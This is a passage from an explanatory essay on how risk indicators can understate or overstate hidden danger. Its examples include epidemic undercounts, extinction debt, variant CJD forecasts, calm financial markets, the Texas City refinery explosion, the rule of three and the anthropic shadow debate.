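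The method avoids the weaknesses of testing in Wuhan, but it assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as everyone else. If wealthier people both flew more and had more exposure, or if sick people went abroad for treatment, the true number would be lower than the estimate. If some cases among travellers went undetected, it would be higher. Imai and colleagues counted only illness serious enough for hospital, so their figure does not cover all infections.

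### When the record exaggerates

Six days later China's confirmed total had reached 440, ten times as many. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of 1.8 days. But in a 22 January update, Imai and colleagues concluded that Chinese detection and reporting had substantially improved, so at least part of the rise came from authorities finding old infections. Their own estimate had risen to 4,000 because exported cases had risen from three to seven, and they warned that this did not mean the outbreak had doubled.

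If ascertainment itself doubles every Tₐ days, recorded cases double every T′ days, where

1/T′ = 1/T + 1/Tₐ

If infections double every six days, and the share that testing detects also doubles every six days, the case count doubles every three days. This can't last, since the share detected cannot exceed 100 percent, but it can mislead people in the first weeks of an outbreak, when they are trying hardest to measure growth.

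Falling ascertainment has the reverse effect. Science Friday's *Major Undercount In COVID Cases Makes Our Tracking Data Less Useful* (2022) reported estimates that the United States recorded 43 percent of infections during the Delta wave, 26 percent during the Omicron wave and 7 percent by April 2022, as people moved to home tests. Between the Delta wave and April 2022, infections could have risen sixfold without changing the count. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina told the programme that trends would still be "pretty accurate". That is reasonable over a few weeks, but not over a period in which the recorded share falls that far.

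Counts can also include people who turn out not to have the disease. Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish confirmed cases from probable and suspected ones, which lack laboratory confirmation. The total falls when laboratories later rule some of these out. Johnson and colleagues list such downward revisions among the problems that nowcasting methods still need to handle. A nowcast that allows only for additions could raise a figure that is already too high. Anyone using an estimate of hidden cases, such as those for the 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo, therefore needs to know whether it was based on confirmed, probable or suspected cases.

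Once an epidemic declines, delay makes the reading too high, because published cases still reflect the larger numbers of earlier days. With a ten-day delay and infections halving every ten days, published cases are twice as high as they would be without the delay. AIDS diagnoses lagged infections by years. *Correcting the Actual Reproduction Number* gives back-calculated peaks in new HIV infections of 1982 for West Germany and 1983 for France and the UK. In the United States, some calculations that the CDC workshop considered put the peak among homosexual men as early as 1981, yet the workshop expected national diagnoses to keep rising through 1993. Hospitals had to prepare for the projected illness, but rising diagnoses were not evidence that infections were still accelerating.

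## How danger can build while the reading stays flat

An indicator can stay flat as danger builds if it measures something other than what is accumulating. Faster and more complete reporting does not fix this. A delayed or incomplete case count does not have this problem, because it still rises when an epidemic grows.

### Extinction debt

Clearing part of a forest can doom a species that is still common in the rest. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues, calls these extinctions a debt because they come generations after the damage that causes them. Down To Earth's *Doomed to extinction* (1994) reports Tilman's warning that some apparently thriving species could disappear within a century or so, even if nobody destroyed any more habitat.

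The argument rests on a model of a landscape divided into patches. For the strongest competitor, which no other species can displace, the model comes down to one equation. Let p be the share of all patches that the species occupies, c the rate at which it colonises new patches, m the rate at which it dies out in occupied ones, and D the share of patches that people have destroyed. Then

dp/dt = c·p·(1 − D − p) − m·p

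The species gains patches by colonising intact, empty ones and loses them through local extinction. Gains and losses balance when p = 1 − D − m/c. If D reaches 1 − m/c, losses always exceed gains and the species eventually dies out everywhere.

Suppose a species dies out in 2 percent of its patches a year and its colonization rate, c, is 2.5 percent a year. It settles at 20 percent of the landscape. If people clear a quarter of all patches at random, the species still occupies 15 percent the next day, about 14 percent after ten years, and about 10 percent after a century. A wildlife survey would find a modest decline, although in the model extinction was certain from the day of the clearing.

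Tilman and colleagues predicted that the best competitors would go extinct first, because in their model these species are the slowest to colonise new patches. They also predicted that the same amount of clearing causes more extinctions where habitat is already fragmented. The order of extinctions is probably a less secure result than the delay, because it depends more on details such as the model's single uniform habitat. Most species live in several habitats, and a strong competitor in one can be a weed in another.

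The debt also depends on the habitat staying as it is. People can cancel it by restoring enough land before the species is gone, which in the example means bringing the destroyed share back below 20 percent. An ecologist could have seen the problem on the day of the clearing by comparing the intact share of the landscape, 75 percent, with the 80 percent (m/c) that the species needs. Estimating m/c takes years of data on colonisation and local extinction, which a list of the species present does not supply.

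### Warming after emissions stop

Global temperature also lags behind its causes, mainly because the oceans warm slowly. James Hansen and colleagues have long called the warming still to come "in the pipeline". In *Young People's Burden* (2016), they estimated that human activity causes the planet to retain an extra 2.5 watts per square metre, and assumed that each watt eventually warms it by 0.75°C. The 1.15°C of warming up to 2015 therefore accounted for about 1.55 watts, and the other 0.95 watts implied roughly another 0.7°C.

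An earlier paper, *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), gave a larger figure because it included slower processes. It put the gap between the actual temperature and its long-term level at 2.0°C. About 0.6°C of this came from the slow warming of the oceans, and 1.4°C from the gradual loss of ice sheets and changes in vegetation, which darken the Earth's surface so that it absorbs more sunlight.

Other climate scientists expect almost no further warming once emissions stop. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher et al., 2020) compares models' estimates of the Zero Emissions Commitment, the change in global temperature after net carbon dioxide emissions end. In *Many Scientists Now Say Global Warming Could Stop Relatively Quickly* (Berwyn, 2021), Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, says the current understanding is that warming levels off if net emissions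 fall to zero.

The two answers differ because Hansen and colleagues held the composition of the atmosphere constant, while the Zero Emissions Commitment assumes that emissions stop. The oceans and land continually absorb carbon dioxide, so its concentration stays constant only if people keep emitting enough to replace what is absorbed. If emissions stop, the concentration falls, and the cooling effect of that fall roughly cancels the warming still to come as the oceans heat up.

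The Zero Emissions Commitment is therefore the right measure of how much warming past carbon dioxide emissions have made unavoidable. The pipeline figure estimates the warming that would follow if the atmosphere stayed at today's composition, so quoting it as unavoidable harm overstates the case. "Almost no further warming" refers to carbon dioxide alone, and levelling off does not mean cooling. Small differences also matter. When MacDougall and colleagues wrote, the world had warmed by about 1°C, so another 0.1°C would have used up a fifth of the room left below a limit of 1.5°C.

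The planet's energy balance shows a build-up that a thermometer does not. If the Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, it will warm further as long as the atmosphere stays the same. To forecast what happens after emissions stop, scientists also need to know how fast the oceans and land will remove carbon dioxide.

### Variant CJD in Britain

Nobody could estimate even roughly how much delayed harm variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD) would cause. People get this fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". The British public ate contaminated beef in the 1980s and early 1990s, but doctors did not recognise the human disease until 1996.

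Early forecasts varied very widely. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes worst-case scenarios of many hundreds or thousands of cases. In the end the UK recorded 178. The epidemic peaked in 2000, and the last known British patient died in 2016.

The forecasts varied so much because the first few cases fitted both a small epidemic and a huge one. Suppose all the infections happened in the same year and ten people had fallen ill within eight years. Roberts and colleagues eventually estimated an average incubation period of 12 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4. On those figures, about 9 percent of eventual cases would have appeared by year eight, so the final total would be about 110. If the average were 20 years, with a proportionally wider spread, fewer than one in a thousand would have appeared by then,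 and the total would be about 13,000.

Back-calculation could not reliably estimate the number of variant CJD infections, as it had for AIDS, because nobody knew which meal had infected a patient, and so nobody knew the incubation period. That became clear only from the shape of the epidemic, after cases had peaked and begun to fall.

Even then it was clear for only part of the population. People inherit two copies of the gene for the prion protein, and at one position each copy carries one of two variants, M or V. About 40 percent of people of European ancestry have two Ms. All but one of the genetically tested patients with a definite diagnosis had two Ms. The exception had one M and one V, and died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely exposure. In other prion diseases, people with this combination have fallen ill 30 to 50 years after exposure. The decline in cases after 2000 therefore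 did not rule out a second wave among the other 60 percent.

In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) expected another peak long after the first, at around 11 cases a year, with a 95 percent range of 1 to 65. Their model included infection through blood transfusions as well as food.

Researchers also looked for the hidden infections directly, by testing appendixes and tonsils that surgeons had removed for other reasons. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* lists surveys that found no abnormal prion protein, and others that found it in 1 in 10,000, 1 in 4,000 and finally 1 in 2,000 samples. In a population of 60 million, 1 in 2,000 would be 30,000 people, about 170 times the number of recorded cases.

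These surveys came closest to measuring the build-up, but what they measured is still uncertain. Roberts and colleagues note that some positive samples dated from before 1980, when nobody had yet documented BSE, and others came from people born after 1996, when strict food controls were in place. Some carriers of the protein may never fall ill. A review, *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, suggests that the small size of the epidemic may reflect a strong natural barrier to infection between cattle and humans. To forecast deaths, researchers would have needed a test that identified which carriers would become ill.

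The latest estimates are reassuring. Roberts and colleagues estimated a 48 percent chance of no further cases and forecast 2.7 on average. Their pessimistic scenario, which assumed very long incubation and greater susceptibility in the other genetic groups, produced up to 65 cases over the coming decades. These figures may be somewhat low, because when the researchers fitted their model only to cases up to 2006, it predicted about 7 more by 2023, and there were 18. But a similar error now would still mean a very small epidemic. The early warnings were right that an accurate low count could not rule out thousands of deaths, although those deaths did not occur.

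### Calm markets and borrowing

In financial markets, a low reading of risk can add to the danger, because people borrow more when they think risk is low. Variant CJD was different, since its course did not depend on how people read the early case counts.

The usual reading of risk in financial markets is volatility, or how much prices swing around their average. The economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that long periods of calm encourage risk-taking that can end in a crisis. Economists have since described how this could happen through the rules banks use to limit risk.

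Suppose a bank keeps enough of its own money, its equity, to cover a fall of two standard deviations in the value of its assets. If σ is the standard deviation, the most it can hold is

assets / equity = 1 / (2σ)

This ratio is called leverage. When σ is 5 percent, a bank with £10 million of equity can hold £100 million of assets by borrowing the other £90 million. If markets become calmer and σ falls to 2.5 percent, the same rule allows £200 million of assets and £190 million of borrowing. The bank has followed its rule throughout, but a 5 percent fall in its assets would now wipe out its equity, where previously it would have taken a 10 percent fall.

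If volatility then returns to 5 percent, a fatal loss is only one standard deviation away. With normally distributed returns, the probability of such a loss has risen from about 2 percent to about 16 percent per period. The rule also requires the bank to shrink again by selling assets. When many banks sell at once, prices fall and volatility rises, which forces further sales. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov coined the term "volatility paradox" for the idea that low volatility can make a systemic crisis more likely.

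Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether crises follow calm. They collected monthly stock prices from 60 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, and adjusted them for inflation. For each year they calculated the standard deviation of the 12 monthly returns. Because what counts as calm differs between countries and centuries, they then estimated a slowly moving volatility trend for each country, using only data that would have been available at the time, and measured how far volatility lay above or below it.

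The researchers compared volatility's average deviation from trend over the previous five years with an existing list of banking crises. Once they had allowed for income, inflation, changes in public debt, the quality of political institutions and recent crises, the level of volatility did not predict a crisis, but a long period below trend did. Each 1 percent by which volatility was below trend raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01 percent. The effect was smaller when they averaged over one year (0.64 percent) or ten (0.84 percent). Their explanation is that imbalances take several years to build up, and that people eventually stop seeing a very long calm as unusual.

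These appear to be percentage points. A typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or a 2.7 percent chance each year. With volatility three points below trend, which is roughly the average deviation, the chance would about double, to a little under 6 percent. Most calm years would still pass without a crisis starting.

Danielsson and colleagues also found evidence for the intermediate steps. In 37 countries with credit data since the 1960s, long periods of low volatility preceded unusually heavy lending. In 31 countries with data since the 1980s, financial institutions' leverage rose after such periods, even after the researchers allowed for growth in lending.

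The evidence on lending and leverage covers only the past few decades, so it cannot explain the whole 211-year pattern. A third factor, such as general optimism about the economy, could also cause both calm markets and heavy borrowing. Unusually high volatility may predict crises too, as Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer's draft of *Learning from History* (2016) reported. In the final version, that result disappeared once the other variables were included, but the estimate for high volatility was too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. The data also end in 2010, before most of the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

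Volatility in the United States was low in the years before 2008. Banks' borrowing relative to their equity and the growth rate of lending were better signs of danger at the time, which is why many warning systems for banking crises now rely on credit.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining and marketing that the site's injury rate was the "best ever".

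That detail comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), whose *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that BP and the refinery's managers measured and rewarded safety almost entirely through injuries and days off work. Their main indicator was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, not counting deaths. A contractor had died in a fall at the refinery two months before the managers reported their best ever rate.

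Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, each of which usually harms one person. Engineers call preventing these accidents personal safety. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and it depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and regular inspection. Better footwear and stricter rules about ladders can lower the injury rate without making an explosion any less likely.

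At Texas City, process safety worsened while personal safety improved. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager linked this decline to a 2003 decision to stop counting completed tasks towards bonuses.

The causes went back further. An internal BP review found that the refinery had cut maintenance spending by 41 percent during the 1990s, and capital spending by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. Pipes corrode for years before they burst, so the danger from such cuts could build while the injury rate fell.

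The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at all five of its US refineries. The panel thought this had given the company false confidence. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the Chemical Safety Board investigator Don Holmstrom said that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. The agency had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at BP's Texas City refinery, in 1998.

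People at BP gave explicit warnings before the explosion. Those warnings are useful evidence because investigators who already know about an explosion will naturally find warnings, and a rise in recorded leaks can partly reflect better recording. A 2002 study for the company called personal safety at the refinery excellent, but raised serious concerns about a major accident because there had been more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. In March 2004 a pipe burst, and the resulting fire did $30 million of damage. That August the process safety manager told colleagues that such events were easy to ignore because they were rare. In a survey later that year, consultants found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among the workforce.

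Management responded mainly with more personal safety measures. Staff recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour in 2004 under a programme that did not usually examine equipment or management systems. After a process accident killed two workers in September, the plans managers presented to BP's senior executives again focused on individual compliance with rules.

Leaks, overdue repairs and broken instruments would have given a better picture of the danger than the injury rate did. Before the fatal restart, managers had identified faults in three pieces of the tower's equipment, including the device that measured how full the tower was, but nobody had repaired them. The industry has since adopted indicators of this kind. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes a 2010 American Petroleum Institute standard that sorts process safety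 indicators into four tiers. Companies can report the top two publicly and use the others within each plant. BP was already counting its leaks in 2004, though, so such a standard could have helped only if managers had given the leak count as much weight as the injury rate.

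## What a low or empty record can and cannot show

An indicator can measure the harm people fear promptly and completely and still read zero until the disaster happens, as a refinery's count of explosions does before the first one. A clean record gives some information about the future, but how much depends on what people know about the process behind it.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

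The philosopher David Hume set out the general problem in 1739. He accepted that people constantly use what they have observed to draw conclusions about what nobody has observed, but he asked what justifies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument and rejected both. A strict proof cannot justify these inferences, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would assume that experience is a guide to the future.

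The best-known example is in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell concludes that the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". The chicken's record of being fed was accurate and grew longer every day. But it supported a forecast only if the man's reasons for feeding the chicken would stay the same, and more meals could not establish that.

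People who extrapolate growth need a premise of the same kind. If a clinic sees one, two, four and then eight cases over four weeks, one analyst may assume the level will hold and expect about eight next week, while another may assume the doubling will continue and expect 16. Both project a regularity from the same four numbers. Philosophers have looked for a general way to tell good projections from bad ones, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concluded that there seems to be "no rewarding general answer". The analysts would do better to find out whether the patients infected one another than to look for a general rule.

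### The rule of three

Statisticians put a number on a clean record by stating the premise openly. Suppose that each of n trials carries the same chance p of a harmful event, and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance of seeing no event at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no events in n trials falls to 5 percent when p, the chance of an event in each trial, is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If p were any higher, an empty record would be less than 5 percent likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper confidence bound, and they call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the advice for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They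 recommend the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, which makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The absence of reactions in these patients therefore does not show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

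The same reasoning works for years instead of patients. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of L years without an event is e^(−hL), so the bound on h is 3/L. Thirty event-free years put it at 0.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the next ten years is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 10) ≈ 63 percent

A clean record lasting a generation is compatible with a better than even chance of disaster in the next decade, but only barely. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, only one in 20 records of that length would be clean.

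### When the hazard has been rising

Now suppose that the hazard has been doubling every T years and has reached h today. It was h/2 one doubling time ago and h/4 two doubling times ago. Adding up the hazard over a record of L years gives

total past hazard = h · (T/0.693) · (1 − 2^(−L/T))

The chance of a clean record is e to the minus this total, so the bound again comes from setting the total equal to 3:

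h ≤ (2.1/T) / (1 − 2^(−L/T))

If the hazard doubles every five years, the upper bound on the present hazard from a 30-year record is 0.42 a year, about four times the bound under a constant hazard. If the doubling continues, the upper bound on the chance of an event in the next decade is 99.99 percent.

A longer record hardly lowers the bound. As L grows, the term 2^(−L/T) shrinks towards zero, and the bound falls towards 2.1/T but never below it. The early years add almost no evidence because the hazard was then so small that a clean record was nearly certain. With a five-year doubling time, even a thousand clean years provide no more evidence than 7.2 clean years at today's hazard.

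| Course of the hazard | Bound on the present hazard after 30 clean years | Bound on the chance of an event in the next 10 years | Lowest possible bound on the present hazard, however long the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 5 years | 0.007 a year | 4% | 0 |
| Constant | 0.10 a year | 63% | 0 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 0.16 a year | 85% | 0.10 a year |
| Doubling every 10 years | 0.24 a year | 97% | 0.21 a year |
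| Doubling every 5 years | 0.42 a year | 99.99% | 0.42 a year |

If the hazard doubles steadily, the next doubling time contains as much hazard as the whole of a long past, as with the wheat on Bartlett's chessboard. A long clean record therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, a chance as high as 95 percent of an event within the next doubling time, whatever the doubling time is.

The limit of 2.1/T assumes that the hazard has been doubling throughout the record. If the hazard was constant for 25 years and then doubled once over the last five, the earlier years count for much more, and 30 years without an event lower the limit to 0.19 a year.

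A record with no events is compatible with every row of the table, so it cannot show which one applies. Evidence about the trend has to come from events that are more frequent than the disaster, such as leaks at a refinery, or from knowledge of what causes the disaster.

### A bound is not an estimate

A bound of 99.99 percent means that the record cannot show whether an event is likely or unlikely. For example, if the true hazard is now one in a thousand a year and doubles every five years, the chance of an event in the next decade is only about 2 percent.

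To get an estimate, people have to combine the record with what they knew before, which statisticians call a prior. Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors initially expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15 percent, and are 95 percent sure that the risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate falls to 0.022 percent, and they can be 95 percent sure that the risk is below 0.11 percent, about one-sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

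The large fall in the estimate depends on the prior that Winkler and colleagues chose. They also tried several standard priors meant to express ignorance. The resulting 95 percent limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8 percent, so none of these priors was neutral. When the data contain no events, the result depends heavily on the prior.

Treating the bound as a cautious estimate can even make people less careful, by leading them to underestimate the danger. A newborn girl, Casey, whose father is one of the three statisticians, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. About 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative before her. With no false positives so far, the rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that figure gives a 1.8 percent chance that Casey had the disorder. A rate of 1 in 14,000, based on the record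 and on what experts knew about the test, gives a 5.3 percent chance, because a positive result is stronger evidence of the disorder when false positives are rarer.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding bounds together also makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose a company has five refineries, each with 30 years free of explosions. Adding their five bounds of 0.1 gives 0.5 explosions a year. But the company as a whole has also gone 30 years without an explosion, so the bound for all five refineries together is 0.1 a year.

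### How much a low reading counts

Bayes' rule gives the general answer. As Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains it, evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. For a low reading this means

odds of danger after = odds of danger before × (chance of the reading if the danger is real ÷ chance of the reading if it is not)

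Suppose an animal virus infects an average of one person a week in a region. Health officials think there is a 10 percent chance that it has just begun to spread from person to person. If it has, average weekly cases will double from one to two, four and eight. Otherwise the average will stay at one. The table shows what the officials should conclude from a weekly count of three cases or fewer, taking each week on its own.

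| Week | Average cases if the virus is spreading | Chance of three or fewer if it is spreading | Chance of three or fewer if it is not | Probability of spread after a count of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| 3 | 4 | 43% | 98% | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 4% | 98% | 0.5% |

A low count in the first week is no evidence either way, because it is equally likely whether or not the infection is spreading. By the fourth week, the same count is strong evidence against spread. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of unrelated events. Counts vary more when infections come in clusters, so with real counts it would probably take longer to tell whether the infection is spreading.

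Before taking comfort from a low reading, people should work out how high it would be by now if the danger were real. If reports arrive two weeks late, a low count that would have been reassuring in week four is not reassuring until week six. The early counts of variant CJD offered little comfort because a huge epidemic with a long incubation period could also have started slowly. If Texas City's injury rate would have been just as low with corroded pipes as with sound ones, then low injury rates, however many, gave no reason to lower the estimated probability of an explosion.

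The contrast agent is a less extreme case. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. Seeing no reactions is therefore weak evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one, but fairly strong evidence that its risk is not 5 percent, because at that risk the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 in 5,000.

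### The opposite fallacy

A reading's failure to show that we are safe does not by itself mean that we are in danger. In week one of the example, the officials should still put the chance of spread at 10 percent, the same as before they saw the count.

A prior estimate of risk should usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have turned out badly. Most small things stay small, including most small outbreaks, some of which die out by chance. If one cluster of infections in a hundred grows into a large epidemic, and the latest count is equally likely whether or not a cluster will grow, the chance of a large epidemic remains 1 percent. The base rate and the harm that could follow from being wrong may still justify precautions, but the latest count adds no reason for them.

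Base rates also matter for alarming evidence, such as the near misses that investigators find after an industrial accident. To judge how strongly those near misses indicated danger, investigators would have to count near misses at similar plants that never had such an accident. More than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years at Texas City would be a much stronger sign of danger if other refineries had ten than if they had 75.

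The probability of danger before a reading must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible reading, weighted by how likely each reading is. In week three of the example, four or more cases would raise the probability of spread from 10 to 77 percent, and three or fewer would lower it to about 5 percent. High counts have a 7 percent chance and low ones 93 percent, so the weighted average is 10 percent. To be consistent, anyone who would treat a high count as evidence of danger has to treat a low one as at least slight evidence of safety.

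If someone takes rising cases as proof of danger and flat cases as a sign that danger is building out of sight, their warning cannot be tested, because no reading could count against it. Claims of hidden build-up can still be checked against evidence. Tilman's extinction debt depends on the share of habitat that is still intact, which ecologists can measure. Researchers who suspected hidden variant CJD infections tested stored tissue, and the early surveys that found nothing were evidence against a very large epidemic.

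A useful warning therefore includes a date and a number. The officials could announce in week one that, if the virus is spreading, there is a 96 percent chance of more than three cases in week four. If only two cases appear that week, they could still argue that the virus is spreading more slowly than they thought. They may be right, but slower growth would leave more time to respond.

### The anthropic shadow

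Some records without catastrophes may be misleading because a catastrophe would have left nobody alive to read them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate how often catastrophes that could end human life occur. Their examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, whose frequency is estimated largely from traces found on Earth. The "shadow" covers the disasters that cannot appear in our past because they would have prevented our existence.

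Their model considers a single period. A catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories in which people are still around to look back, the share that contain a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, although the true probability was 50 percent. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true probability to this share the overconfidence parameter, which is 5.5 here. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that nobody would survive.

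This leads them to reject a well-known argument about physics experiments. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays with more energy than any particle accelerator produces have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without triggering a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy everything. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find an intact planet no matter how common such collapses were.

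Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the bias does not exist. He agrees that survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out. We can then estimate the true rate from the frequency in the record, just as we would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from a long series of tosses.

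Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions that they survived, though each had a 90 percent chance of ending life. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, and the proposed correction would multiply it by 5.5 to give a true rate of 1 in 2. Given that people survived, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 15 times more likely if the rate is 1 in 2 than if it is 1 in 11. But survival through all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower rate. Combined, the evidence favours a rate of 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to one. In Thomas's view, the case for a correction neglects the base rate, because it uses the first comparison, which takes survival as given, and leaves out the evidence from survival itself.

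It still seems relevant that nobody could have observed a fatal eruption. Bostrom compares this to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where a catch without small fish gives no evidence about whether the pond contains any. Thomas replies that the comparison depends on where the net came from. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Evidence can therefore be informative even when the observer could not have obtained anything different.

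Thomas supports this with two imaginary people. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history and finds some eruptions but no fatal ones. She could have found a dead planet, so no shadow affects her, and she can use the record in the normal way. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

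This is a strong argument against multiplying historical rates by a correction factor, but it depends on a disputed assumption about when people should set their expectations equal to known chances. Thomas applies this rule to people in ordinary circumstances, who know who and where they are. Some philosophers instead start by imagining a person who knows only that they are someone. Learning which person they are is then evidence for histories that contain fewer people, including those in which disaster comes early. Thomas admits that this part of his argument is bound to be controversial. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, though its author is "extremely uncertain".

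The choice of method may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to avoid the bias by using the Earth's late formation. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Thomas reports the paper's 95 percent bound as an average of at least 2.5 billion years between catastrophes. The rule of three, applied to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, gives about 4.5 billion. If the rate stays constant, either figure makes such a catastrophe extremely unlikely in the next century.

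It is reasonable to assume a constant yearly risk for exploding stars and supervolcanoes. Thomas takes humanity to be 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk of extinction had been constant at 7 in 100,000, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving that long. But those 200,000 years contain almost no evidence about dangers that people have created recently. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war between major powers. That puts the upper bound on the current yearly risk of such a war at 3.7 percent if the risk has been constant, and higher if it has been rising.

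## Why many rising trends stop

The causes of growth in an epidemic often don't persist, so projecting a trend forward can overstate danger as easily as a low reading can understate it. An outbreak can end by chance while it is small, grow more slowly than the exponential formula implies, slow because people change their behaviour, or reach a limit.

### Luck in the first few cases

An outbreak can grow only if R, the average number of people one patient infects, is above 1. Even then growth is not certain, because the first patient may happen to infect nobody.

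Let q be the chance that an outbreak with one initial case dies out. If the first patient infects m people, the outbreak ends only if all m of the chains they start end, which has probability q^m. So q must equal the average of q^m over all values of m. In the simplest model, patients transmit at a constant rate and have a constant chance of recovering at any moment, which gives q = 1/R. With R = 2, half of all outbreaks that start with one case die out.

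Real patients differ much more in how many people they infect. Epidemiologists often describe this with a negative binomial distribution, in which a smaller dispersion parameter k means that fewer people cause most of the infections. The equation for q is then

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

Setting k to 1 gives the simplest model again. If k is 0.1 and R is still 2, about 74 percent of patients infect nobody, and q rises to 0.89. Such a low k is realistic, since *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives values of about 0.1 for the original Covid-19 virus, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

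| Independent introductions (R = 2) | Chance that all die out, k = 1 | Chance that all die out, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 3% | 56% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 10% |

If an animal virus has become able to spread between people and keeps infecting farm workers, it is therefore unlikely to keep dying out by chance. The same is true of an established outbreak. With k = 0.1 and 50 people newly infected, the chance that all their chains of transmission die out is about 0.3 percent.

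Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, showed that this kind of variation makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. The outbreaks that survive have usually had an early superspreading event. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, the first patient in a surviving outbreak infects about 14 people on average. The next two generations average 34 and 72 cases, so growth soon slows to about doubling. Someone who saw one case become 14 and assumed the same 14-fold growth for two more generations would forecast more than 2,500 cases.

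Chance also limits forecasts for outbreaks that cannot last. In *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, Drake (2006) found that final outbreak size is highly uncertain even when the forecaster knows the transmission and recovery rates exactly. In his simple model, an outbreak with R = 0.5 reaches two cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

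### Growth that is slower than exponential

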